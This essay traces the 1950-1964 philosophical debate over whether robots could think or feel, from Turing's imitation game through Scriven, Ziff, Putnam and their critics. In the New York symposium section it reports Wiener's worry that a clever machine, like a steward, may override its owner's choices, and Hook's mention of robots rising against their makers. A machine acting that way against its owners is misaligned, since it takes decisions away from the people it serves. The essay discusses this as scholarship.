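# Michael Scriven and the philosophers' debate on minds and machines, 1950–1964

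## Turing's question and Scriven's first answer in 1953

In the 1950s and early 1960s, a small group of analytic philosophers argued about whether a robot could think, feel or be conscious. They used "robot" to mean an imagined machine that behaves like a human being, which no machine of the day came close to doing. The example interested them because a robot would show the behaviour we take as a sign of mind without having a living body. In people, that behaviour always comes with a living body, so we ordinarily don't have to decide which of the two the word "conscious" depends on. Michael Scriven wrote two papers in this debate, one in 1953 and one for a New York symposium in 1959, and changed his view between them.

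### Turing's game and the meaning of "think"

The British mathematician Alan Turing opened the debate with an article in the journal *Mind* in October 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* recounts that Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with the imitation game. In this game, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, known only as X and Y, and must work out which is which. The machine tries to mislead the questioner, while the person tries to help. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling them apart correctly after five minutes.

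Turing also answered what he called the argument from consciousness. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had declared in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that anyone who applies this argument consistently must also doubt that other people have minds, since nobody feels anyone else's thoughts. This leads to solipsism, the view that one can be sure of no mind but one's own, and Turing expected most people to accept his imitation game as a test rather than become solipsists. The underlying question of what justifies our belief that other people have experiences is called the problem of other minds.

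The philosophers who read Turing's article had been trained in the ideas of Ludwig Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle. Wittgenstein had taught that a word for a sensation gets its meaning from its public use. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle attacked what he called the official doctrine, which holds that each person lives through two histories, a public one of the body and a private one of the mind that nobody else can witness. Ryle held that when we describe people as exercising qualities of mind, we mean their "overt acts and utterances themselves", not hidden episodes behind them. Many readers took this for behaviourism, the view that to have a mental state is to behave, or be disposed to behave, in certain ways. For someone with this background, "Can machines think?" was a question about whether the word "think", as we use it, could apply to a machine, which was the inquiry into usage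 that Turing had wanted to avoid.

If being in pain is nothing more than being disposed to wince, complain and so on, then a robot with those dispositions is in pain.

### Two early replies

In *Can Machines Think?*, Wolfe Mays (1952), a philosopher at Turing's own university, Manchester, points out that the Oxford English Dictionary contrasts a machine with "a being having life, consciousness and will". On that definition a conscious machine is close to a contradiction, and Mays admits that the puzzle is in a sense of our own making. He says that if a machine repeated "I feel toothache", we would suppose there was a gramophone record inside. He proposes reserving the word "robot" for anything that copies our outward activity without an inner life.

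Mays borrowed another argument against behaviourism, one that does not depend on the dictionary, from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis. Physicists can identify middle C with 256 vibrations a second only because people could already recognise the note without knowing about vibrations, and could measure vibrations without listening for the note. In the same way, anyone who correlates pain with a pattern of behaviour must already know what pain is like. The correlation is then a discovery, and an uncertain one, since nobody can list exactly which behaviour goes with "seeing green". Mays also gives a weaker example, of a man who feels pain in a molar although the dentist finds nothing wrong with it. This is not a counterexample to behaviourism, because a behaviourist equates the pain with the wincing and complaining, not with the state of the tooth.

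Donald MacKay, a British physicist who worked on information theory, approached the question from engineering. *From Mechanism to Mind* (MacKay 1953), a lecture given in November 1952, starts with the thermostat, which acts as if it had a goal because the results of its activity feed back to control it. The lecture then describes a machine that prints English words at random from a stock of 5,000, with the chances of each word weighted by the words before it. After "eaten my", a word for food becomes more likely. Signals of success and failure could adjust the weights, so that the machine would gradually learn to make sense. MacKay concluded that specifying a behavioural test exactly in effect specifies a mechanism that can meet it, so anyone who says what a machine will never do has begun to describe how to make one do it.

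MacKay's verdict on whether the machine would have a mind was "Not proven". He thought the real limit was how well we understand human personality, since we can build into a machine only what we can describe.

### "The Mechanical Concept of Mind"

Scriven, born in England in 1928, studied mathematics in Melbourne before he turned to philosophy at Oxford. For part of the 1950s he belonged to Herbert Feigl's group at the Minnesota Center for Philosophy of Science, which did much of the American work on the mind–body problem (how mental states such as pain are related to physical states of the body). In the notes to *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1958), Feigl thanks Scriven as one of three colleagues who disagreed with him on fundamental points, each for different reasons. He also names Ryle and Hilary Putnam among the "visitors or collaborators". Putnam later spoke about robots at the same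 New York symposium as Scriven.

"The Mechanical Concept of Mind" came out in *Mind* in 1953, three years after Turing's article in the same journal. The account of its argument here is a reconstruction that has not been checked against Scriven's text or any commentary that quotes it, so the general position is more reliable than any single step.

On this reconstruction, Scriven begins by supposing that a machine can calculate, learn, converse and generally do what people do. He does not rest his argument on some task that machines will always fail, as Descartes did in the seventeenth century when he held that no machine could ever give sensible answers to whatever was said to it. MacKay's principle shows why that was a poor strategy by 1953.

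The next step is to deny that any of this settles whether the machine is conscious. Behaviour is a sign of consciousness, but a sign can occur without the thing it normally indicates, as when an actor winces without pain. Mays gives a similar example for thinking, in which a man picks the Derby winner by sticking a pin in the racing page and gets the expert's result without the expert's judgment. Rakover (2023) still argues along these lines, reasoning that a robot which imitates human behaviour is only one of many mechanisms that could produce it.

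Behaviourists have an answer to the example of the actor. An actor stops wincing when the play is over, and we catch pretenders by such lapses, but the robot never lapses. The general form of this reply appears in an article from the Royal Institute of Philosophy, which argues that a total pretence would be a way of life and not a pretence. This is a good reply to anyone who rests the whole case on acting, but it shows only that we would lack one familiar way of telling behaviour and pain apart, not that they are the same thing.

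Scriven therefore needs something other than behaviour to decide the matter, and "alive" does that work. The core of the argument is short:

1. Only a living thing can be conscious.
2. A machine made of mechanical parts is not alive.
3. So no such machine is conscious, however it behaves.

Scriven's premises do not mention performance, so he can concede a great deal about what robots might do, since a robot that performs better is still a robot. The second premise also shows that his objection depends on what the machine is made of, and not simply on its having been manufactured. Harnad, in *Can a machine be conscious?*, asks us to imagine a human being assembled molecule by molecule in a laboratory, and few people would doubt that the result was conscious. Such a creature would be alive, so Scriven's argument does not apply to it. The argument rules out consciousness only in machines whose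 parts are like those of a clock or a computer.

This puts Scriven at odds with both behaviourists and dualists. He holds, against the behaviourists, that two things could behave alike even though only one of them is conscious. He also doesn't need to suppose, as dualists do, that people have a non-physical ingredient that robots lack, since being alive is an ordinary property of bodies that biologists study. Descartes, who thought the mind could exist without any body, would have rejected the first premise.

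It is less clear whether the argument counts against Turing. Mays read the imitation game as a new definition of thinking, and if he is right, Scriven's second step is a direct objection to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia reads Turing more modestly, as claiming that success in conversation gives us good grounds, which need not be conclusive, to credit a machine with intelligence. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, thinks the standard interpretations are all mistaken. Whichever reading is right, Turing's reply to Jefferson is a more serious problem for Scriven, because it needs no definition of thinking.

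### A robot that winces

In 1953, Scriven held that a robot could behave exactly as an injured person would without this showing that it was in pain. The robot might wince when something strikes its arm, complain that it hurts, protect the arm for a few days and afterwards avoid whatever did the damage. But our evidence that a person with the same injury is in pain is also the wince, the complaint and the avoidance. This raises the question of why that evidence is good enough for the person if it is too weak for the robot.

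MacKay had already warned in his lecture that anyone who frames a deductive test to exclude the artefact risks failing it themselves in the eyes of everyone else.

Part of the difficulty goes away once we stop asking for deductive proof. Mays argued against Turing that a person can be directly aware of his own states and still have indirect knowledge of other people's. He thought statements about behaviour make statements about experience probable without entailing them. Scriven can say the same, but this does not explain why identical behaviour should be good evidence about the person and poor evidence about the robot.

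The best reply open to Scriven is that the same sign can be stronger evidence in one setting than in another. A fuel gauge reading "half" is good evidence of petrol in an ordinary car but no evidence of it in a showroom mock-up with no tank, and distrusting the mock-up's gauge gives a driver no reason to distrust his own. In the case of pain, each of us knows that his own wincing goes with pain in a living human body. Other people share both the wincing and the living body, while the robot shares only the wincing. This reply adds the living body to the old argument from analogy, which John Stuart Mill used to justify belief in other minds. Long (2010), in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, defends a position close to this one and complains that supporters of machine consciousness assume too readily that a subject's biological nature has no bearing on what its behaviour means.

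So the doubt about the robot does not automatically extend to people, and to that extent Turing's dilemma fails. But Scriven's analogy with the fuel gauge does not by itself favour life over other possible conditions for pain. We know independently that the tank matters to the gauge, because we can open the car and trace the connection. Nobody has traced such a connection between life and pain. Each of us can generalise only from his own case, in which life comes together with many other things, such as a certain body temperature, a childhood and a nervous system organised in a certain way. If the organisation is what matters, a robot might have it.

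Gordon Barnes, who spoke in the discussion of MacKay's lecture, thought that analogy, on a purely logical basis, would require us to credit the artefact with a mind just as we credit other people. He also doubted that analogy is how we know other minds at all, since a child seems to know whether its parent is angry long before it could follow an argument. He wanted to know whether we would intuitively believe that there was somebody there, even though we knew that the thing consisted of valves and wires. He suspected that this was a harder test than any MacKay had considered.

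McLaughlin and Rose (2018), in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, asked ordinary people something like Barnes's question. They described silicon robots that behave just as certain living beings do and asked whether the robots would have the same conscious states. Most respondents said no. This is decent evidence that Scriven's first premise, or something near it, is built into how people use words like "pain", but not that they are right about the robots.

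That difference matters because the first premise has two readings. It may be a remark about language, that we do not call anything "conscious" unless it is alive. On this reading the premise raises no doubt about other people, who are plainly alive, but it also settles very little. Turing had predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction, and if usage can change, we cannot learn from the usage of 1953 whether the wincing robot suffers. The premise may instead be a claim about the world, that whatever lacks life in fact lacks feeling. That claim would answer the question people care about, but Scriven would need evidence for it.

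"Alive" also needs a definition that does not assume the conclusion. If it means growing, feeding and reproducing, an engineer could presumably add those functions to the robot, as MacKay's principle suggests, and it is hard to see why being able to reproduce would make a robot more likely to feel a blow to the arm. If "alive" means having the sort of life that includes feeling, the first premise is true but the second assumes what Scriven set out to show. Scriven may mention mechanical parts to block the first option, by tying life to what a thing is made of. But the argument would then depend on the materials, and Scriven would need to explain why they matter.

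People also believed in one another's pain for thousands of years without knowing what was inside anybody. Suppose an old friend has an operation and the surgeon finds wires. In MacKay's comparison, the wires correspond to the nerve cells a surgeon ordinarily sees, and nobody thinks that nerve cells fall in love either, only that the person does. Yet it follows from Scriven's two premises that the friend never felt anything. Some people would accept that, perhaps including Paul Ziff, who argued in 1959 that only living things can have feelings. Most would at least hesitate, which is a problem for Scriven because, on his 1953 view, finding the wires should have settled the matter.

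## The 1959 New York symposium: Wiener, Scriven and Putnam

Scriven wrote his second paper on robots for the third annual New York University Institute of Philosophy, a two-day meeting held in New York on 15 and 16 May 1959. Sidney Hook, a philosopher at the university, edited the proceedings, *Dimensions of mind* (1960). About thirty philosophers and scientists contributed, under three headings: the mind–body problem, the brain and the machine, and concept formation. The contributors on machines included Scriven, Putnam, the physicist Satosi Watanabe, the philosopher Arthur Danto and Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Most of them were mainly interested in what machines might be able to do, according to Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, and Danto's chapter dealt most directly with consciousness.

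### Wiener on slaves and machines

Wiener thought that the growing complexity of machine programs raised questions "of a quasi-moral and a quasi-human nature", and compared them to an old problem about slavery. He was interested in whether slavery works rather than in its cruelty, since he did not suppose that people would feel any moral responsibility for a machine's welfare. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener held that these qualities are "by no means perfectly compatible". A clever slave tends to insist on his own methods over his owner's, and to the extent that he gets his way, he is no longer a slave.

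People have intelligent machines so that they don't have to work out each step themselves, which puts them in the same position as a landowner who buys a clever steward to run his estate. If the landowner has to approve every purchase and sale, he may as well run the estate himself. If he leaves the decisions to the steward, he may find at harvest that the steward has sold the wheat at a time and price he would never have agreed to.

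The difficulty arises as soon as the machine's way of doing a job differs from the one its owner would have chosen. The machine does not need a will of its own, although the word "insist" suggests that it does. Wiener could therefore raise the difficulty without deciding whether machines feel anything. His point in New York was also narrower than his warnings about automation elsewhere in 1960, when he attacked the belief that a machine must remain under human control because humans made it. Hook came closer to those warnings in his closing note to the papers on machines. He wrote that the situation in *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1921 play in which robot workers rise against their makers, might some day happen.

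### Scriven's honest robot

Scriven named his paper "The Compleat Robot: A Prolegomena to Androidology" after Izaak Walton's seventeenth-century fishing manual, *The Compleat Angler*. He took more seriously the possibility that Wiener had put aside, or was at least willing to joke about it. He wrote that questions about robots' feelings might lead to "novel moral causes", such as Societies for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots. Such a society would need to know which robots could suffer, and Scriven thought the imitation game was an "oversimple" way to find out.

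Harris describes the test that Scriven proposed instead. We teach a robot English and teach it not to lie, then ask it whether it has feelings or is a person. Scriven wrote that the first robot to answer "Yes" will qualify, which Harris takes to mean that it will qualify as a person.

The rule against lying corrects a weakness in Turing's game for this purpose. A machine in the imitation game has to pass for human, so if the questioner asks whether it ever has toothache, it will say yes whether or not that is true, and its answer is worthless as testimony. Scriven's robot does not have to pass for human, so it has no such incentive to lie.

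The test also differs greatly from his position in 1953, when he ruled out conscious robots because they are not alive. The new test does not check whether the robot is alive, and what the robot says about itself can decide whether it is conscious.

Scriven proposes to treat what a suitably built robot says about its feelings as we would treat the word of a person whom we knew to be incapable of lying. Suppose that engineers build a robot with sensors in its arms and teach it to talk roughly as parents teach a child, by showing it when people say "ache" and when they say "itch" and correcting its mistakes. They also build it so that it never asserts a sentence that its own records contradict. Somebody drops a hammer on its arm, and the robot says that the arm hurts. The engineers ask whether it really feels pain or is only saying so to get the arm repaired, and it answers that it really feels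 pain. We would have no further doubts if the person incapable of lying told us this, so on Scriven's proposal we should have none about the robot.

But a speaker who cannot lie can still be wrong. This hardly matters when people report their own pain, because it is difficult to see how someone could sincerely believe he was in agony and be mistaken. It matters for the robot because we are less sure what it is talking about. When the hammer fell, a damage signal passed from the arm to the robot's central circuits, and the robot had learned to say "pain" when such signals arrived. Its "Yes" may be an honest report of that signal. The main objection to Scriven's test is therefore that being unable to lie does not show that the robot means by "feeling" what we mean by it.

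What the robot's answer shows then depends largely on how it learned the word "pain". If its teachers applied the word to its damage signals from the start, they had already assumed that it has pains, and its answer only repeats that assumption. If they taught it the word entirely from human cases, by pointing out people who had hurt themselves, the robot has to judge whether what happens in its own circuits is the same sort of thing as what happens in those people. This is the problem of other minds as the robot faces it, and the robot has no better evidence on it than we do.

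A defender of Scriven can reply that children learn in much the same way. Parents tell a child that its knee hurts long before the child can say so itself, and nobody concludes that the child's later complaints are worthless. On Wittgenstein's view of meaning, a robot that uses "pain" correctly in every circumstance means what we mean. This is a good reply, but it makes the final question of the test almost redundant. If correct use is enough, the robot showed that it understood the word during its lessons, and its "Yes" is just one more correct use. The reply would also bring Scriven close to the behaviourists he had opposed in 1953. Mays would not accept it, because he argued that we must already know what pain is like before we can connect it with behaviour. The test deals much better with the suspicion that the robot is lying than with the suspicion that it has no feelings.

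Watanabe's objection to Scriven concerned the machine's material, not language. He said that a machine made of protein might be conscious, but that one made of vacuum tubes, diodes and transistors could not be expected to be. He admitted that he had no proof, "except that it is obvious according to well-disciplined common sense". He added that a conscious machine made of protein would no longer be a machine, but a man-made animal. This is close to Scriven's own view six years earlier, and like Scriven then, Watanabe does not explain why protein should make the difference. If a robot made of transistors honestly answered "Yes", Watanabe would have to hold that it was mistaken about its own pain, and common sense is weak support for that claim.

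### Putnam and the Turing machine

In "Minds and Machines", Putnam used machines to examine philosophers' arguments about people, not to find out which robots have feelings. His main tool was the Turing machine, an abstract computer that Turing had described in the 1930s.

A Turing machine works on a tape divided into squares, each of which holds one symbol. The machine reads one square at a time, can print a new symbol there, and can then move one square left or right or stay where it is. It is always in one of a limited number of states, and a table lists what it does next for each combination of state and symbol. Hensel (2008), in *From Weak to Strong Functionalism, and Back*, borrows a small example from the logician Stephen Kleene. This machine has one working state, S1, and a state of rest. If it reads a 1, it leaves the 1 alone, moves one square to the right and stays in S1. If it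 reads a 0, it replaces it with a 1 and stops.

This machine starts on the leftmost of three 1s followed by a 0. It passes over the 1s, changes the 0 into a fourth 1 and stops. If we write each number as a row of that many 1s, the machine has added one to three.

The table fully describes how S1 works without specifying what S1 is made of. An engineer could build the machine out of gears or electrical relays, or a clerk could follow the table with a pencil. Putnam calls S1 a logical state. The position of the gears, or the condition of the relays, is the physical state that realises it in a particular machine. Not every material would serve, as Hensel points out, but many would, and someone could know the whole table without knowing which one the builder had used.

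Putnam thought our own situation was similar. People knew a great deal about pain, anger and belief, and about how one leads to another, long before they knew anything about nerve cells. A person can also say that he is in pain without first examining his brain, just as a machine can report that it is in a certain logical state without first examining its circuits. In *Functionalism, machines, and incorrigibility* (2014), first published in 1972, Richard Rorty credits Putnam with explaining in this way how a machine could match the "privacy" of the mental.

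### The robots' mind–body problem

In *Robots* (1964), Putnam retells the argument of his 1960 paper as a story about a community of robots. They speak English, have sense organs and can form theories, but they know nothing about what they are made of or where they came from. Putnam suggests they might have a creation story and a set of robot gods on a robot Olympus.

Seeing something red puts one of these robots into a certain internal state, and it says "red". If it later finds out that the object was not red, it says that the object only looked red. It never says that something seemed to look red but didn't really look red, and neither do we. We seem unable to be wrong about how things look to us, and philosophers have often explained this by saying that each of us has direct access to his own mind. Putnam explains it by how we use the word "looks". Any state that a speaker cannot tell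 apart from looking red counts as looking red, so neither the robots nor we can make this mistake.

After some centuries of science, the robots discover that whenever something looks red to a robot, a part of its circuitry called flip-flop 72 is on. (A flip-flop is a switch-like circuit that stays in one of two positions until a signal changes it.) Some of their philosophers say that seeing red has turned out to be nothing other than having flip-flop 72 on. Others answer that this was an empirical discovery and that "it looks red" obviously doesn't mean the same as "flip-flop 72 is on", so there must be two properties. Another group argues from illusions. When a robot seems to see something red and nothing red is there, they say, it still sees something red in some sense, and this cannot be the flip-flop, because the flip-flop isn't red.

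Human philosophers had used all of these arguments about sensations and brains, and Putnam claimed that the robots' versions are exactly as good as ours. A robot can say "it looks red" without giving any reasons or having heard of flip-flops, but it can properly say "flip-flop 72 is on" only on the basis of theory and observation. The rules for using the two sentences therefore differ, just as the rules for "I see red" and "my brain is in state S" differ for us. If that difference proves that human sensations are not physical, it proves the same about whatever corresponds to sensations in the robots. Putnam wrote that a philosopher who relies on this argument must be ready to "hug the souls of Turing machines to his philosophical bosom", which few dualists would want to do.

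The conclusion does not depend on the details of the story. Putnam held that the logical side of the mind–body problem must arise for any computing system that uses language, constructs theories, has sense organs, can experiment, and starts with only a superficial knowledge of its own make-up but learns what it is made of by investigation. In the introduction to a later paper, *The mental life of some machines*, Putnam (1975) said more bluntly that these issues have nothing to do with any special character of human experience.

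This leaves open whether the robots who identify seeing red with flip-flop 72 are right. Putnam defended them against the objection that two expressions with different meanings can never pick out the same thing. Physicists identify light with electromagnetic radiation of certain wavelengths, although nobody could have learned this from the meaning of "light". Some philosophers also objected that a sentence such as "pain is the stimulation of C-fibres" (a type of nerve fibre) has no normal use, so anyone who asserts it is giving its words new meanings without saying so. Putnam replied with an example, retold by Hensel, that "I am a hundred miles away from you" would have had no normal use before people could write to one another. Letters gave it one without changing the meaning of any word in it. A new scientific theory might do the same for the sentence about pain. We would need reasons to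 accept such a theory, for instance that it explained what we already know about pain and predicted something new. Nobody had one in 1960, and Hensel thinks this kept Putnam from endorsing the identification.

By 1964 Putnam had a reason to reject the claim that having the sensation of red is the same as having flip-flop 72 on, at least as a claim about properties. Robots in a community might share the same psychology but be built in quite different ways. Each could truly say "I have the sensation of red", in whatever sense robots can say it, although only some of them had a flip-flop 72. The two properties therefore cannot be the same. Putnam accepted that materialism is false even for robots, if materialism means that all properties are physical. A property can be non-physical in this sense without implying a soul. Being in check is an example, since a chess king may be made of wood or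 ivory or be a pattern on a screen.

### What Putnam left open

Some readers thought that Putnam had shown only that a robot could simulate human behaviour. He considered this an astonishing misunderstanding, because his argument was about the rules that govern what robots and people say, and about what follows from those rules. But he was careful not to claim that the robots were conscious. He usually put "sensations" and "know" in quotation marks when he applied them to robots, and wrote that he had "not argued that 'sensations' are sensations". He claimed only that talk about robots' "sensations" has the same logic as talk about sensations.

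The philosopher Kurt Baier disputed this likeness in an unpublished paper that he read in 1962. He argued that when I say something looks red, I say it because I know that I am having the sensation, whereas the robot's circuits merely cause it to speak. Putnam conceded that the robots of his 1960 paper were too simple in this respect, since they gave their reports automatically. A better robot would have many internal states that affect one another. Whether it reported a "sensation" would depend on whether it "understood" the words and "wished" to tell anyone, and a robot philosopher could then use Baier's argument to prove that it was not merely caused to speak.

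Baier also argued that some experiences are painful in themselves, whereas an engineer could rewire a robot to welcome a state it used to avoid. Hensel replies that a robot might be too complex to rewire in this way, and that people also come to enjoy tastes they once found disgusting. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because someone who has learned to like olives may say that they taste different now. Baier can allow that, since he denied only that the very same experience could be unpleasant for one person and pleasant for another.

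Putnam's argument does not refute a dualist who appeals to his own experience rather than to the meanings of words. This dualist says that he has pains, that he knows what they are like, and that no description of his brain includes this. A robot philosopher would produce the same sentences, but the dualist can answer that they are true when he says them and false when the robot does. Putnam cannot show that this is wrong, since he has not claimed that the robots feel anything. He can reply that the dualist's case now depends entirely on a difference between himself and the robot that the dualist has asserted without support.

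Putnam ended the 1960 paper with three possibilities. Either no argument by any philosopher has ever thrown light on whether people have souls, or some argument for mechanism is correct, or some dualist argument proves that both human beings and Turing machines have souls. He left readers to decide which was plausible.

Wiener, Scriven and Putnam asked different questions, and the robot with the injured arm helps show how those questions are related. Wiener asked whether such a robot, if clever enough to be useful, would keep doing what its owner wanted. Scriven asked whether it felt the blow, and was prepared to trust its answer. Putnam would expect a "Yes" from any robot whose internal states were related to one another as ours are, even one that had never heard of flip-flops. But he did not think this settled whether the robot was conscious, and in 1964 he concluded that the question calls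 for a decision and not a discovery. Only Wiener's question could be answered without knowing anything about the robot's feelings. But if Scriven was right to trust the robot's answer, we would also have to consider the cruelty of slavery, which Wiener had set aside.

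## Ziff on the feelings of robots, and the replies

In January 1959, four months before the New York symposium, the American philosopher Paul Ziff published a five-page paper, "The Feelings of Robots", in the journal *Analysis*. Ziff cited Scriven's 1953 article and defended much the same conclusion, which Scriven was about to give up.

### Ziff's argument

Ziff held that robots cannot have feelings because they are "mechanisms, not organisms, not living creatures", in the words that Long quotes in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*. Set out in steps, the argument is:

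1. Robots are mechanisms.
2. Mechanisms are not organisms, so they are not alive.
3. Only living creatures can literally have feelings.
4. So robots cannot literally have feelings.

Scriven's version left it unclear whether the link between life and consciousness was a fact about the world or about words. Ziff meant it as a fact about words. He thought that only expressions referring to living creatures can fill the gap in "... feels tired", so "the robot feels tired" is a contradiction unless the speaker is using a figure of speech. He said that a robot could break down but could not be dead. He treated many other verbs the same way. Robots may calculate but will not literally reason, and they may take things but will not literally borrow them, even if they bring them back.

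Better engineering would not weaken Ziff's argument. As Okamoto (2018) says in *"The Feeling of Robots" Debate*, the argument does not rest on any particular technological premise. On Ziff's view, a robot that could pass for your neighbour would still be a robot. But his argument has the same weakness as Scriven's first premise, read as a remark about language. Usage can change, so we cannot learn from it whether an injured robot is suffering.

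Ziff also made an argument about programming that does not depend on the word "alive". He wrote that what a robot does "will depend on the whim of the man who makes it". An engineer could build one that acts exhausted after lifting a feather, or one that cries out when somebody gently strokes it. We can therefore learn from its behaviour how the engineer programmed it, but not how it feels. Ziff concluded that "there are not psychological truths about robots but only about human makers of robots".

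This adds a reason, missing from Scriven's 1953 position, why a wince might be good evidence of pain in a person but poor evidence in a robot. An engineer chose the connection between injury and wincing in the robot and could have chosen differently, whereas nobody chose it in the person.

I doubt that the point reaches as far as Ziff took it, though.

Because an engineer can choose how a robot behaves, we cannot infer its feelings from its behaviour without knowing how it works, but the robot may still have feelings. The engineer also has less freedom than Ziff's examples suggest. An engineer who wants a robot to last must make it protect its arm from hammers and not from feathers, and its wincing then serves the same purpose as ours.

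### The two Smarts

In April 1959, *Analysis* printed two replies by two brothers, each two pages long. J. J. C. Smart, who taught at Adelaide, wrote *Professor Ziff on robots* (1958), and Ninian Smart, later a well-known scholar of religion, wrote "Robots Incorporated". (Some catalogues date Ziff's paper and both replies to 1958, when the volume began.) Okamoto treats the dispute mainly as one between Ziff and J. J. C. Smart. The objections below come from weak points in Ziff's argument and from J. J. C. Smart's other work, not from the replies themselves, so they should not be attributed to either brother.

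J. J. C. Smart's best-known paper, "Sensations and Brain Processes", also appeared in 1959. In it he defended the identity theory, the view that sensations are brain processes, and wrote that science increasingly lets us see organisms as physico-chemical mechanisms. Anyone who believes that people are mechanisms will reject Ziff's claim that mechanisms are not alive, since people are alive.

The objection defeats Ziff's argument if "mechanism" has its wide sense. Ziff could answer that he meant the word more narrowly, as an assembly of manufactured parts, which would avoid the counterexample. But he would then have to explain why an assembly of lifeless parts must itself be lifeless, when a living cell is made of molecules that are no more alive than a transistor is.

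Another objection is to Ziff's claim that only living creatures can literally have feelings. Descartes thought that the mind is conscious but not alive, since on his view only the body is alive. The philosopher Gareth Matthews, whom Long cites, found another example in L. Frank Baum's children's book *Ozma of Oz*, where a clockwork man named Tik-Tok thinks, speaks and acts once wound up, although he is not alive. Descartes may have been wrong and Tik-Tok does not exist, but readers understand both ideas without trouble, which would be hard to explain if "conscious but not alive" were as plain a contradiction as "married bachelor". This counts against Ziff's claim about language, but it leaves open whether everything that feels is in fact alive.

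### Putnam's Oscar

Putnam wrote "Robots: Machines or Artificially Created Life?" for a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in December 1964. In it he took up whether his imagined robots were conscious, a question he had left open in 1960.

He imagined a robot named Oscar that is psychologically isomorphic to human beings, which means that it obeys the same psychological laws, whatever it is made of. Two people can obey the same laws and still behave differently, because the laws are statistical and allow for individual differences. Having a psychology in this sense does not guarantee consciousness either. The mechanical mice that the engineer Claude Shannon built as a model of conditioning had a psychology, but nobody would say that they were conscious.

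Putnam called the question of whether Oscar was conscious the problem of the "civil rights of robots", because he thought it might become that, and sooner than people expected. Robots might one day exist and argue that they were alive and conscious. He preferred to discuss it while people could still be disinterested.

Putnam first considered arguments against Oscar, without attributing them to anyone. One holds that a robot is like a phonograph record, and that when we laugh at its joke, we are really enjoying its programmer's wit. Putnam answered that this is true only if the programmer has worked out the robot's every routine in advance. Such a robot could learn nothing that its programmer didn't know, so it would not be isomorphic to a human being. If Oscar instead starts out as helpless as a baby, grows up among people and eventually makes a joke, the programmer has invented only a system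 that could one day produce new jokes.

Another argument, close to Ziff's remarks on programming, is that a robot has no character of its own because someone could reprogram it to do the opposite of what it did before. Putnam replied that a surgeon might do the same to a person. If an operation turned a criminal into a good citizen but left him able to learn and change, perhaps even back into a criminal, the surgeon would not have made him a monster. Because Oscar is isomorphic to us, Oscar can be reprogrammed only to the extent that we can.

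Putnam thought these arguments also shared a deeper fault. They rely on the robot's being an artefact whose behaviour its maker designed, and it just happens that human beings are not like that. If we discovered that superintelligent creators had made us and had foreseen everything we would ever say, we would have to conclude from these arguments that we had never been conscious.

Putnam was equally critical of the arguments that Oscar has feelings. If J. J. C. Smart's identity theory is right, the sensation of red is a certain process in the human brain. Oscar has no brain processes, so it seems to follow that he has no sensation of red. A defender of Oscar might reply that the sensation is a broader state, that of having either the human process or its counterpart in Oscar. Putnam complained that identity theorists had told him nothing to help him choose between these two views. If he was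 right, the identity theory could not show that robots have feelings, even if it was true of people.

Another argument for Oscar is that everyday words such as "angry" get their meaning from a rough psychological theory that we all share, according to which, for example, insults provoke anger and anger leads to aggression. Oscar fits the theory as well as we do, so he can be angry in the same sense. Putnam rejected this argument in 1964, although it resembles functionalism, the view later associated with him, on which a mental state is defined by its role among inputs, outputs and other states. He argued that scientific theories can turn out to be false, as the theory of phlogiston did, and then the things they describe do not exist. If "pain" got its meaning from such a theory, it would make sense to say "I think I have a severe pain, but I'm not sure". He added that we also use "pain" to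 report what we feel, and that a theory about how pain relates to other states leaves this use out.

### Soft androids and second-order robots

Putnam then considered an argument that Ziff had put to him in conversation, though he warned that Ziff might not accept this version of it. Unlike the 1959 paper, the argument explains how we tell whether something is alive. If something in your garden looked and grew like a flower, but you took it apart and found gears, vacuum tubes and tiny furnaces, you would call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. So structure, not behaviour, settles whether a thing is alive, and Oscar's structure shows that he is not.

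Putnam replied by imagining an android made of soft material resembling protoplasm. Its makers have given it the same psychology as Oscar, for the same purpose, and programmed it to the same extent. On Ziff's account we might have to say that the android is alive and conscious and that Oscar is a mere machine, only because one is soft and the other hard. Putnam did not think the meaning of "alive" forces us to say this. Plants do very little, so it is natural to judge whether they are alive by their structure. With something that acts like an animal or a person, the way its behaviour is organised matters much more. Oscar's structure and behaviour point to different answers, so some people find it obvious that he is a machine and others that he is alive.

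He also argued that we can imagine a robot in love or mad with power, but not a married bachelor, so it cannot be a contradiction to say that Oscar is alive. This argument also applies to the 1959 paper, but it is weaker than the case of the android. People can seem to imagine impossible things, as generations of amateurs did when they tried to square the circle. Long similarly complains that it is easy to pretend that a lifeless thing has a stream of consciousness, but not easy to conceive of this coherently.

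The remaining view was that Oscar either is or is not conscious, but we can never find out which. Putnam answered it by imagining that the robots build their own robots, which he called ROBOTS. A robot philosopher knows how a ROBOT is built and what psychological laws it obeys, and he can imagine what he would experience if he were one. He may still conclude that ROBOTS might or might not have sensations, and that no robot will ever know. Putnam thought that we, as observers, would see no reason to believe in a hidden property that the robot philosopher has failed to detect. He argued that we are in exactly the same position towards robots.

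Putnam concluded that the question whether robots are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". We have to decide whether to treat them as members of our linguistic community, and until we do, "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false. If we had to decide, he preferred to call robots conscious, because discriminating against them for their hard bodies seemed to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

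The story of the ROBOTS persuades only those who already doubt that there is a hidden fact about the robots themselves. Someone who thinks robots may really have sensations will say that the robot philosopher's question is a good one and that we are wrong to dismiss it. The comparison with skin colour also causes trouble for Putnam. Those who denied people rights because of their colour were wrong about them, since these people could suffer whatever anyone had decided. If Oscar is like the people who were denied rights, there is also a fact about him to discover.

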